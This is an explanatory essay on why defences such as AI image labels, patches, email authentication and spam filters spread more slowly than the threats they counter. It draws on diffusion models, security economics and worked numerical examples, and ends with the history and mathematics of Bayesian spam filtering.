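# Why defensive technologies spread more slowly than the threats they counter

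## What it means for a defence to lag behind a threat

Defensive technologies are tools and practices that limit the harm people can do with other technologies, such as spam filters, antivirus programs, fact-checks and signed records of where a photograph came from. Security writers have complained for years that defences reach the people who need them later than threats reach the people who misuse them, and AI systems that write malicious code or fake a video have renewed the complaint. How true this is depends on what "later" means, and people use the word in several ways.

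The labelling of AI-made images is an example of a defence that lags behind a threat. In March 2026, for Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, one writer spent a few weeks making more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posting them on five social platforms. Warning viewers that such a picture is synthetic takes a chain of companies: the toolmaker has to write a machine-readable marker into the file, and the platform has to keep the marker, read it and show the result. All five platforms had promised to label such content, and every company in the chain had done some of the work, but the best two platforms, LinkedIn and Pinterest, labelled 67% of it, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. In *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points to mismatched formats. Instagram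 recognised some images from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, while Pinterest picked up OpenAI's version of a shared standard but not Google's.

### Diffusion and the S-curve

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice through a population of possible users over time. Economists usually draw it as an S-shaped curve, following Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 charted how American farmers took up hybrid corn seed. A few users start, the middle of the population follows in a rush, and the stragglers come in slowly until nearly everyone who will adopt has done so. A working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, gives the standard formula for the share of adopters *Y* at time *t*:

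*Y* = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃*t*))

Here δ₁ is the ceiling that adoption approaches, δ₂ shifts the curve earlier or later in time, and δ₃ sets how fast adoption rises. The rise is fastest when adoption is at half its ceiling.

In one family of models, adoption follows an S-curve because users differ. Large, rich or skilled organisations find the technology worth having first, and others follow as it becomes worthwhile for them. In another, adoption spreads like an epidemic, as each new user teaches others and so reduces the uncertainty that held them back. In neither case does the best technology have to spread quickly. Fink and colleagues stress that clearly superior technologies can spread slowly because of rigid institutions, missing infrastructure, habit or badly aligned incentives.

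The S-curve also doesn't show how much people use a technology once they have it. *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* (Menéndez, Fink and Raffo, 2026) gives the example of electricity. A country can adopt it while many homes remain off the grid, and a connected home may run lamps for years before it runs a refrigerator. This difference matters a great deal for defences, because a tool that is installed but not used protects nobody.

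### Four measures of lag

A threat and its defence each have a curve, one for attackers and one for the people or systems at risk. Four measures describe how far the defence trails:

- Arrival lag is the time between a threat's first wide use and the first working defence against it.
- Coverage lag is the time between a threat reaching a given share of its possible users and the defence covering the same share of the people or systems at risk.
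- The enforcement gap is the share of adopters who have installed a defence but have not switched on the part that blocks anything.
- Response lag is the time between a single attack or false claim and the defence's answer to it.

Coverage lag uses a method from the study of economic development. In 1994, Vietnam reached the number of personal computers per head that the United States had in 1980, so it trailed by 14 years at that level. Coverage lag is the same subtraction applied to attackers and targets, and it also changes with the level chosen.

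In *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) described a gap similar to the enforcement gap. They studied information technologies that many firms acquired but few put to work, and called the distance between cumulative acquisitions and cumulative deployments the "assimilation gap", a definition that Swanson quotes in a survey of the field. They pointed out that the adoption curve changes shape depending on whether one counts purchases or working installations. A chart of purchases can therefore make a defence look nearly universal when hardly anyone is running it.

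AI image labels can look fast or hopelessly slow, depending on the measure. The arrival lag is over, since the markers exist and toolmakers have applied billions of them. The coverage lag is still growing because anyone can use an image generator, while only some platforms read the markers, and those read only some of them. The enforcement gap looks large. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms, all eight stripped out the marker, and only YouTube added a warning, which it placed inside the clip's description. Yet where labelling works, the response lag can be close to zero, because a platform can read the marker at upload, before any viewer sees the post, which no human fact-checker can match. A company could accurately cite the arrival and response figures in its defence, and its critics could accurately cite the other two against it.

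### A worked example of exposure

Lag matters because of the harm a threat can do in the meantime. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, part of the dispute over whether researchers should publish software flaws, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2001) graphed the danger from a single flaw over time. Danger rises as more people learn of the flaw. It jumps by orders of magnitude when somebody writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, because people with no skill can then run it. It falls when the developer issues a patch, a software update that removes the flaw, but never to zero, since many computers go without the update. Schneier called the area under this graph the "Window of Exposure".

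The same idea applies to a whole population of attackers and targets. In the invented numbers below, each year's exposure is the share of attackers who use a new tool multiplied by the share of targets that the defence does not cover. In year 3, for instance, 80% of attackers have the tool and 80% of targets lack cover, so exposure is 64 points. This means that in 64 of every 100 possible pairings of an attacker and a target, the attacker has the tool and the target lacks cover.

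| Year | Attackers using the tool (%) | Targets covered (%) | Exposure (points) | Targets covered if the defence comes a year earlier (%) | Exposure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 38 | 20 | 32 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 64 | 45 | 44 |
| 4 | 90 | 45 | 49.5 | 70 | 27 |
| 5 | 90 | 70 | 27 | 85 | 13.5 |
| Total | | | 188.5 | | 126 |

A one-year head start for the defence cuts total exposure by about a third. Two thirds of that reduction comes in years 3 and 4, when nearly every attacker has the tool and a late defence would still be spreading. The head start makes almost no difference in year 1, because few attackers have the tool yet.

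If a third of adopters install the defence but never let it block anything, total exposure rises from 188.5 to 229 points for the late defence and from 126 to about 187 for the early one. The early defence with this enforcement gap therefore leaves about as much exposure as a defence that arrives a year later without the gap.

The calculation favours the defence by assuming that it works perfectly wherever it is switched on and that attackers choose targets without regard to who is covered. Real attackers look for unprotected targets, so partial coverage protects less than the table implies.

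### Speed of diffusion and the offence-defence balance

People often confuse the speed of a defence with the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The idea comes from the study of war. Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, gave the example of a state that must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million, which makes the balance 3:1.

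If an attacker must always spend $3 for every $1 of defence, as in Lynn-Jones's example, then $6 million is just enough to overcome a $2 million defence. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds this too simple and lets the ratio vary with the amount invested. For any defensive investment *D*, it finds the smallest attacking investment *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of expected success, and uses *D*/*A* as the measure. A higher value means an easier attack, so Lynn-Jones's example scores one third. In the paper's models of ground invasions and of the search for undiscovered software flaws, growth in spending on both sides first favours the attacker, who exploits gaps in the defence, and later favours the defender, who has closed them. Similarly, a wall along half a border is worth much less than half of a complete wall, because attackers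 can go around it.

A balance in this sense describes how much protection a given amount of defence provides, while diffusion describes how many people have adopted it. A patch that is free to download and closes a security hole completely can still be missing from many machines for years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists this "patch lag" among its reasons for thinking that AI often favours the attacker, though much of the lag is slow diffusion. The two ideas overlap when some operators cannot stop their systems to install an update, because downtime adds a real cost to the defender's side of the ratio. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) finds that many ordinary firms spend very little on security, plausibly because they do not expect to be attacked or because internal gridlock stops them from acting in time, and a better defensive tool would not solve either problem.

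A defence can also spread quickly and still fail. An antivirus company can send a new signature, a pattern that identifies a known malicious file, to all its customers within hours. If the attacker then alters the file so that the pattern no longer matches, the signature will not detect it.

Slow diffusion can also affect the offence-defence balance, through the gaps that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. *How Changing Technology Affects Security* (Schneier, 2012) gives the example of the first motorcars. A bank robber could just use one as a getaway car, while a police department had to agree that it needed a car, find the budget, choose a model and train its officers. If only one department did all this, the robber could drive to another town. The essay also argues that a defender must guard against every possible attack, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. This second argument is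 about the balance itself, and would hold even if every police force bought its cars overnight.

AI could therefore move the two in different directions. The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could shift the balance towards defenders in the longer term if investment and coordination continue, a condition that concerns how defences spread.

### Three strengths of the claim

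The claim that defences lag has three versions, which differ in strength, and writers shift between them. The weakest is that defences *often* lag, which a fair number of examples can establish and a few counterexamples don't refute. One more example comes from the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells cyber defence. In 2026 it concluded that attackers had adopted AI faster than governments and companies had adopted it for cyber defence, according to OODA Loop's *Attackers are exploiting AI faster than defenders can keep up*.

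The claim that defences *reliably* lag means that the lag is regular enough for a government to plan around, for instance by delaying the release of a risky capability until the defence is in place. Exceptions weaken this claim, and Schneier himself lists several. Fingerprinting helped the police at once and gave criminals nothing comparable, and he says the same of car immobilisers and house alarms. *Superintelligence Strategy* is pessimistic about the kind of software that hospitals and power companies use, but it exempts frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser.

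The strongest version of the claim is that defences lag because institutions deploy them while attackers are individuals. Schneier's motorcar example supports this. So does the observation by Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything, although they think the overall balance for AI remains unclear. If this explanation is right, old criminal institutions should be slow too, and Schneier reports that the Mafia was slow to move onto the internet and that new groups of internet-savvy criminals sprang up instead. Defences that one person can adopt alone, or that one company can switch on for all its users, should lag less, which is consistent with the Chrome example.

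Defenders can also benefit from their numbers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that nearly everyone has to defend a computer and relatively few people attack them, so defenders can pool what they learn. One victim's discovery becomes an automatic update for thousands of others, and the large market pays for better tools. Large numbers seem to help defenders find a solution but hinder them in applying it, unless a vendor applies it for them. In *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, Schneier argues that institutions adopt new technology late but then use it more effectively, because they have more power to magnify. An institutional defence might therefore start behind and finish ahead. Individuals may also contribute to the lag, since they put off what Everett Rogers, who popularised the study of diffusion, called preventive innovations, which people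 adopt now to avoid an event that may never happen.

### Two biases in the evidence

Threats that defenders stop early tend to drop out of the historical record, so defences look late more often than they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 threats appear, that defenders stop 40 of them before many attackers take them up, and that the defence comes late for 54 of the other 60. A historian who studies only the threats that spread will find that the defence was late in 90% of cases, when the true figure is 54%. Some real cases may belong to the group that the historian misses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. If that work succeeds, the attacks it prevents will be hard to tell apart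 from attacks that nobody was planning.

Some distortions make the lag look shorter instead. Companies tend to hide break-ins for fear of bad publicity, and the causes of a break-in are hard to reconstruct afterwards, which is why *Windows of Vulnerability* calls the true curve of attacks difficult to draw. When a threat spreads unreported, it seems to have arrived later and spread less than it did, so its defence seems to have followed sooner.

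The other bias is almost a matter of logic, since nobody can build a defence against a threat that nobody has foreseen. Schneier's examples of society "constantly responding" include shoe scanners after the shoe bomber and harder-to-forge banknotes after better forgery. These defences did come after the threats, but a defence against a truly unforeseen attack has to, so a long list of such cases proves little about institutions. Smoking is a fairer test because, as Bernardi and colleagues recall, society took decades to act after people widely understood the harm, so ignorance cannot explain the delay. The lag should therefore be measured from when a threat became foreseeable, if that date can be established.

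Comparing the steepness of the two adoption curves is also useful. In the invented example, the attack tool went from 10% to 40% of attackers in one year, while the defence took about a year and a half to go from 10% to 40% of targets. A lack of foresight could explain why the defence started late, but not the extra six months it took to spread.

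## Theory: why defenders would be expected to adopt late

The S-curve describes how a technology spreads, but it doesn't explain why a defence would spread more slowly than the attack it counters. Economists and security researchers have proposed several reasons, which would leave different traces in an adoption record. For example, one implies that adoption stalls at a few per cent, and another implies that many people install a defence but few switch it on.

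### Rewards that come late and out of sight

Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, a paper about preventing addiction, gave the delayed reward as one reason why preventive innovations spread slowly. The reward is also hard to see when it comes. For example, a firm might have a 2% chance each year of a break-in that would cost it $500,000, and a defence costing $3,000 a year might halve that chance. The defence would save $5,000 a year on average, so the firm should buy it. But if an identical neighbour buys nothing, there is a 74% chance that neither firm has a break-in over ten years, in which case the buyer has spent $30,000 with no visible benefit. If adoption spreads like an epidemic, with each user teaching the next, this buyer has very little to teach. Criminals who try a new tool learn fairly quickly whether it brings in money, and so do their friends.

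Buyers who cannot see whether a defence works cannot tell a good one from a bad one. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) applied George Akerlof's account of the used-car market to this problem. Suppose a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers can tell them apart. Buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and when buyers notice that they are getting only bad cars, the price drops to $1,000. Vendors of better security products face the same pressure, so it may be sensible for a customer in such a market to put off buying.

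If delayed and invisible rewards explain much of the lag, adoption should jump after a well-publicised attack. Defences with a benefit that users notice the same day, such as a tidier inbox, should also spread faster than those that only avert a rare disaster.

### Costs that fall on someone else

In an example that Anderson took from the economist Hal Varian, computer users might happily spend $100 on antivirus software for themselves, but would hardly spend $1 to stop their machines from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Such attacks flood a website with traffic from many hijacked computers, whose owners bear almost none of the harm. This is an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who decides. Spam also creates an externality, since its senders bear very little of what it costs everyone else.

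Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. In the United States the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers when it fails.

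Incentives can also prevent a defence from becoming available at all. Anderson imagines the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff have found a way to break into Windows. Telling Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping quiet would allow operations against 400 million Europeans and 100 million Japanese. The agency would get credit for successful operations abroad, but its superiors would probably never hear about the foreign break-ins at home that its silence had allowed.

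Anderson's work with Varian in Berkeley led to the first workshop on the economics of information security in June 2002, as Anderson recalls in *Security Economics*. Varian's own contribution was to work out how much protection people provide when they share a system. In the model in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each party *i* chooses an effort *xᵢ* to maximise

*P*(*F*(*x*₁, *x*₂)) *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*

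where *P* is the probability that the system works, *vᵢ* is what a working system is worth to that party, and *cᵢ* is the cost of a unit of effort. The function *F* combines the efforts, and Varian compares three versions of it using city walls. Under total effort, the strength of one wall depends on the sum of the builders' work. Under weakest link, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. Under best shot, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

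Suppose that effort costs each of two firms 1 per unit, that *P* is 1 − e^−*F*, and that a working system is worth 10 to firm A and 4 to firm B. Alone, A would stop adding effort at 90% reliability and B at 75%. Under total effort, A builds up to 90% and B contributes nothing. Under weakest link, A gains nothing by doing more than B, so reliability settles at 75%. The best level for the two firms together is about 93% under total effort and 86% under weakest link. They provide too little in both cases, but the shortfall is much larger under weakest link.

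Adding more parties widens the difference between total effort and weakest link. If their costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very cheap, which raises everyone's security under total effort. It is also more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive, which lowers everyone's security under weakest link. Finding a flaw resembles best shot because one good researcher is enough, while installing the repair on every machine in a network is closer to weakest link.

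The law can change these outcomes. In the total-effort case, Varian shows that fining the party with the lowest cost of preventing failure an amount equal to everyone else's losses is enough. The weakest-link case instead needs a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall below it pay. Adoption should therefore speed up when a government or payment network moves liability onto whoever can prevent the failure, and lag least where that party already bears the loss.

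### Standards worth little until others adopt them

Some defences do nothing for a lone user. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model a population in which each user adopts only once the benefit exceeds a fixed cost, and the benefit grows with the number of other adopters. If the cost is above the benefit at the start, no one adopts, even though a large group would gain if all its members adopted together. They call this the bootstrapping problem.

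Often a defense works only if two groups adopt it, and each waits for the other. DNSSEC adds signatures to the internet's address directory so that software can detect forged entries. Owners of web addresses gain from signing only if users' software checks the signatures, and users gain from checking only if owners sign. Ozment and Schechter compare the two groups to people who buy video recorders and shops that rent out tapes.

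Provenance standards, which attach a verifiable record of where a file came from, have the same structure. Suppose that signing its files costs a publisher 4 and brings a benefit of 10 times the share of platforms that display signatures. Displaying signatures costs a platform 2 and brings a benefit of 8 times the share of files that are signed. Publishers will therefore sign only if more than 40% of platforms display signatures, and platforms will display them only if more than 25% of files are signed.

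| Starting point | Benefit to a publisher (cost 4) | Benefit to a platform (cost 2) | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% display, 5% signed | 1 | 0.4 | Nobody else adopts |
| 45% display, 5% signed | 4.5 | 0.4 | Publishers sign, then platforms display |
| 10% display, 30% signed | 1 | 2.4 | Platforms display, then publishers sign |
| 100% display, 100% signed | 10 | 8 | Everyone continues |

If 10% of platforms display and 5% of publishers sign at the start, no one else ever adopts. If the costs recur every year, the few adopters lose money and may well give up. Yet full adoption would sustain itself under the same rules, with a surplus of 6 for every publisher and platform, so a standard that stalls may still be a good one.

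The table also shows that the government needs to intervene on only one side. A rule that raised display to 45% would lead publishers to start signing, and the government could repeal it once more than a quarter of files carried signatures. A subsidy that cut the publishers' cost from 4 to 0.9 would also work from the original starting point, because the benefit of 1 would then exceed the cost. The subsidy could end once most platforms displayed the signatures.

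The case histories in Ozment and Schechter fit this theory fairly well. System administrators adopted SSH, a secure way to control a computer remotely, without much trouble, because organisations mostly use it internally and so get the full benefit on their own. Fax machines similarly spread from companies that wanted to connect their own offices. Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to adopt HTTPS, which secures connections to websites, and merchants and banks did, but this was not enough to get everyone else to adopt it. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates, against 40 million registered .com names.

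The model assumes that users respond only to what others have already done. In an earlier model by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, firms also anticipate each other. Identical firms in that model always move to the better standard when they know each other's interests, and can fail to do so only when they lack that information. In the example above, a handful of large platforms and publishers who knew all the numbers might agree to start on the same day, though thousands of small newsrooms would find that harder. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis go further and argue that markets usually overcome such problems, through private negotiation and other means.

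Chan, Dash and colleagues (2006) also simulated internet providers' choices about adopting secure versions of BGP, the protocol that networks use to tell each other how to route traffic, in *Modeling Adoptability of Secure BGP Protocols*. Several secure versions had already made little headway. If thresholds of this kind matter, adoption should stay low for years and then jump when a large company or a regulator acts. News of an attack should raise adoption much less for such a defence than for one that protects its first user.

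### Defences that block legitimate work

A defence that blocks threats will sometimes block something legitimate, and its owner faces the consequences immediately. Suppose a filter handles 100,000 messages, 100 of them malicious, and catches 99% of the malicious ones while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It stops 99 attacks and 999 legitimate messages. People whose messages were blocked will complain the same day, but nobody will thank the owner for the attacks the filter stopped.

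The difficulty is worse with signed communications, because the recipient of an unsigned email often cannot tell a forgery from a genuine message whose sender has never adopted signing. Accepting all unsigned mail forfeits the main benefit of signatures, but rejecting it blocks mail from everyone who has not adopted. Ozment and Schechter add this loss to the ordinary cost of adoption, which makes the tipping point harder to reach. They propose that each sender publish a trustworthy statement that its mail is always signed, so that recipients can reject only the unsigned messages that claim to come from that sender. DMARC uses a similar idea, in which domain owners publish a policy for how mail servers should handle messages that fail a check of their claimed sender.

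Platform companies also have to keep outside developers happy. Anderson argues that Windows had weak security in the 1990s because strict controls would have made programs harder to write, and Microsoft needed developers. Windows NT did have access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges and so bypassed them.

The survey *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists defenders' need for reliability as an advantage for attackers. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and grounded airlines. An attacker whose tool crashes has usually lost only one attempt, although the failure can also reveal the attacker's methods. Defenders who are held responsible for every outage have good reason to test first, or to let a defence report problems without blocking anything. Records would then show a large enforcement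 gap, widest where a mistaken block does the most harm and real attacks are rare.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these mechanisms discourage early adoption, but adaptation by attackers tends to favour it. While few targets have a defence, criminals can choose a school or hospital that lacks it, so even a mediocre product protects its first buyers. Once most targets have it, attackers have fewer unprotected targets and a stronger reason to find a way past the defence, and a single method may then work everywhere. Late adopters therefore buy a defence that has already lost some of its value.

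Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a way to estimate how much learning helps an attacker. If a target has ten layers of defence that each fail 43% of the time, and attackers try independently without learning, about one attempt in 4,600 gets through all ten. If an attacker instead remembers how to defeat each layer once that layer has failed, Lohn's formula gives an average of only about 13 failed attempts before one gets through.

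In this model, a defence keeps much of its value if the defender can detect attackers, throw them out and repair the broken layers. Lohn's example has 15 layers, each of which takes 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of spotting each attempt. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that any of them succeeds is less than 5%, and doubling the number of layers cuts it to a few in a hundred million.

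Varian gets a different result when he models a contest between an attacker and a defender. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to win. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A tool that halves the attacker's costs could therefore start a permanent struggle where there had been no attacks, without any change in the defence.

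If attackers adapt, a defence's recorded effectiveness should be highest soon after release and then fall. Each new attack method would restart the arrival lag and the coverage lag. Defences that a vendor updates centrally should stay effective longer than those that each user has to replace.

### Budgets, approvals and tests

Institutional delay can make defenders adopt late. In Schneier's example, a bank robber drives off while the police department is still arranging to buy a car. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes similar delays in cybersecurity. Organisations have to follow purchasing rules before they can buy a security tool and hiring rules before they can employ someone to run it. Even during an attack, staff may need permission to wipe an infected computer or tighten a phishing filter. An attacker smuggling a hostile program onto a classified network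 doesn't need such approvals.

Attackers face some of these burdens too. The survey notes that state hackers, especially those of Western democracies, have to consider international law, and that criminals and terrorists probably deal with some bureaucracy. Big institutions are also not always slow to adopt. Ozment and Schechter cite a study by Saloner and Andrea Shepard which found that larger banks adopted cash machines sooner than smaller ones, presumably because a bank with many branches benefited more from its own network.

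Some of the delay comes from how an organisation delegates decisions. A government can shorten it by approving a product line once, so that every new release is available immediately, or by letting a technician isolate a machine without asking. If approvals account for much of the lag, effective and ineffective defences should face similar delays because they need the same paperwork, and defences that arrive inside something the institution already uses should face almost none.

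### Why defence might win the race

These arguments apply to defenders who decide one by one, but a provider can often adopt a defence for all its customers at once. Anderson points out that the first copy of a piece of software may cost millions while further copies cost very little. A provider that has built a spam filter can therefore protect its millionth customer for almost nothing. If it turns the protection on by default, customers no longer have to weigh a distant reward or wait for their neighbours. Varian proposed working through providers to counter floods of hostile traffic. If the networks the traffic came from had to pay for the damage, they could press their customers to install protection or include it in the subscription.

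Criminals can also copy software easily, but sharing it is harder for them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* observes that defenders can read hackers' forums and study the tools that hackers publish. Spies also target criminals, so the security software on a criminal's own computer may be the first to record a new technique, and everyone else then benefits.

Anderson did not expect scale to rescue the defender, and the reasoning rests on arithmetic. Suppose that Windows 2000 contains a million bugs and that each takes, on average, a billion hours of testing to appear. A lone attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. A government team with 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, which gives it only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would take 100 million hours. The corrected figures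 make the argument stronger.)

By the same arithmetic, a defender would need about 3 billion hours for a 95% chance of having found any given bug. No human team could do that much work. But Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growing investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender eventually. If they are right, a large enough effort might succeed. They suggest that France's Maginot Line, which stopped short of the Belgian border partly because of its cost, might have done much better if both sides had had twice the resources. They also expect progress in AI to increase the number of software flaws that each side can discover.

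A simple example shows how the advantage shifts from attack to defence. A program has 100 serious flaws. The attacker and the defender search for them independently and with equal effort, and the attacker can use any flaw it has found that the target has not repaired.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if every machine gets each patch | Usable flaws if half the machines get each patch |
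|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

With complete patching, the attacker's stock of usable flaws peaks when each side finds half of them, then falls almost to zero as both sides find more. The right-hand column gives the average stock per machine when only half of all machines receive any given patch. That average keeps rising as both sides get better at searching. Slow diffusion of patches can therefore cancel the advantage defenders would otherwise gain from large investment, which is a reason to worry about the speed of patching even if AI becomes extremely good at finding flaws.

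Garfinkel and Dafoe think the conditions for this pattern are probably not met in missile defence, but may be met in defence against drone swarms.

Lohn finds a different advantage of scale in layered defence. If each layer fails with probability *p*, there are *n* layers, and the defender will accept a small chance *L* of any breach, then the number of independent attacks the defender can withstand is roughly

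*N* ≈ *L* / *pⁿ*

Each extra layer multiplies that number. If each layer fails 43% of the time, about eight more are enough to offset a thousandfold increase in attacks. Lohn cautions that layers may also block legitimate activity, slowing work or annoying users, so there is a limit to how many an organisation will tolerate.

Defenders may also get new capabilities first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how the price of a given level of AI performance falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Dangerous capabilities therefore spread to more people, but the same progress gives the largest investors still better models. Those investors are likely to discover each danger first and could build defences before it spreads, for instance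 by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. The argument is weaker for biotechnology, where Pilz, Heim and Brown acknowledge that attackers may have such an advantage that even a superior model would not help much. The argument also covers only the invention of a defence, which still has to reach hospitals and small firms.

### Sizes that theory cannot supply

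Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* lists nine arguments scholars have made that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict, and nine that defenders do. The arguments for attackers are that they need to succeed only once, choose the victim, the moment and the goal, and can find targets easily, while defenders need reliability, have more bureaucracy, repeat the same weaknesses across many systems, and depend on shared components whose failure spreads. The arguments for defenders are that they design the terrain, can build in resilience, can watch their own networks, and have more local computing power, while attackers have to get past every layer, are fewer in number, need time, risk escalation, and lack legitimacy.

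Most of these eighteen arguments concern the offence-defence balance. Only the ones about reliability, bureaucracy and the greater number of defenders bear directly on how fast a defence spreads. Several of the arguments can be true together. For example, attackers can need only one success and still have to defeat every defence, because only one attempt has to succeed but it has to pass all the layers. In Lohn's formula, *p* raised to the power *n* accounts for the layers and *N* for the attempts, and which argument matters more depends on their values.

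Lohn's survey reports that scholars seem to lean towards offence but have reached no consensus, and it does not try to weigh their arguments. Corsi and colleagues, who are similarly undecided about AI, add that defence needs continual adaptation, which raises the cost of entry for defenders.

The answers depend on quantities that have to be measured, so better models would not resolve this. In the provenance example, a cost of 4 for publishers produces a permanent stall, while a cost of 0.9 produces full adoption. In Varian's contest, a small change in costs determines whether the attacker gives up or never stops. Real costs are hard to measure, and the survey mentions published estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations that differ by six orders of magnitude.

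The mechanisms can also have opposite effects within a single defence. Email signing becomes more useful as more people sign, while a filter becomes a more attractive target as more people install it, and a mail provider usually runs both. Determining which effect is larger for a given defence requires looking at its adoption record.

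## Adoption records: spam filters and email authentication

Attackers found two weaknesses in email early on. Sending a message costs almost nothing, so one person can send millions. The original mail system also didn't check the sender's address, so that person can pose as anyone. Defenders used spam filters against the first weakness and sender authentication against the second. Sender authentication is a set of published records that let a receiving server check where a message came from. Engineers were working on both defenses by 2004. By 2007 most email users had a filter, but in August 2026 only a little over a third of the most popular domains (the part of an email address after the @ sign) had an authentication policy with a request for other servers to block forgeries.

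### The first filters

In April 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, used a programmer's script to flood Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, with advertisements for help with the US green card lottery. Others had spammed Usenet before, but not commercially on this scale. Email users were soon receiving unwanted advertising too.

Mail administrators responded with shared blocklists. When a server sent spam, someone added its address to a list, and everyone who used the list refused mail from that server. Blocklists also stopped mail from innocent people whose provider had a spammer among its customers. Spammers meanwhile learned to send from other people's machines. *Spam Summit* (2007), from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), reports that speakers at a 2007 workshop attributed 95% of all spam to bots, ordinary computers that criminals have hijacked.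 Attackers could easily get the tools. One seller offered a $17 kit for spreading spyware by spam, reportedly with technical support.

Other defenders filtered messages by their content. SpamAssassin, a free program, gave each message points for suspicious features and treated a high total as spam. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described spending six months writing similar rules. Simple rules worked well. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the legitimate mail. But the last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages. Spammers could also test their messages against the same rules. By early 2003, a company called Assurance Systems was offering to run a client's mail through SpamAssassin and report whether it would get past.

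### How a Bayesian filter scores a message

Graham then tried letting a program work out the rules from examples. The method is called Bayesian because it uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability as evidence comes in.

The program starts with two piles of mail, in Graham's case about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It counts how often each word appears in each pile, including words in the routing information and formatting code that readers don't normally see. If a word appears *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate messages, the probability that a message containing it is spam is

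*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

If "mortgage" appears 40 times in the spam pile and twice in the legitimate pile, *p* is 0.010 / (0.010 + 0.001), or 0.91. Without the 2 in the formula, it would be 0.95. Graham added the 2 to protect legitimate mail, because losing a real message is much worse for most people than seeing an advertisement. The program also keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single word can determine the result, and gives 0.4 to words it has no record of.

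When a message arrives, the program picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are farthest from 0.5 and combines them:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*ₙ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ))

Graham's filter treats a message as spam if *P*, the combined spam probability of its words, is above 0.9. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message with just those two words, *P* is (0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01), or 0.9997. "Perl" and "python", two programming languages that Graham's friends often wrote about, each had a probability of 0.01. If the message also contains those words, *P* falls to about 0.25 and the message gets through. The same message sent to somebody who never discusses programming would go to the spam folder.

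The formula wrongly treats words as independent. A message containing "sexy" is more likely than most to contain "sex" as well, so the formula gives the second word too much weight. Graham also assumed that, before the program reads it, a new message is equally likely to be spam or not. Neither assumption mattered much, because most messages get a spam probability close to 0 or 1.

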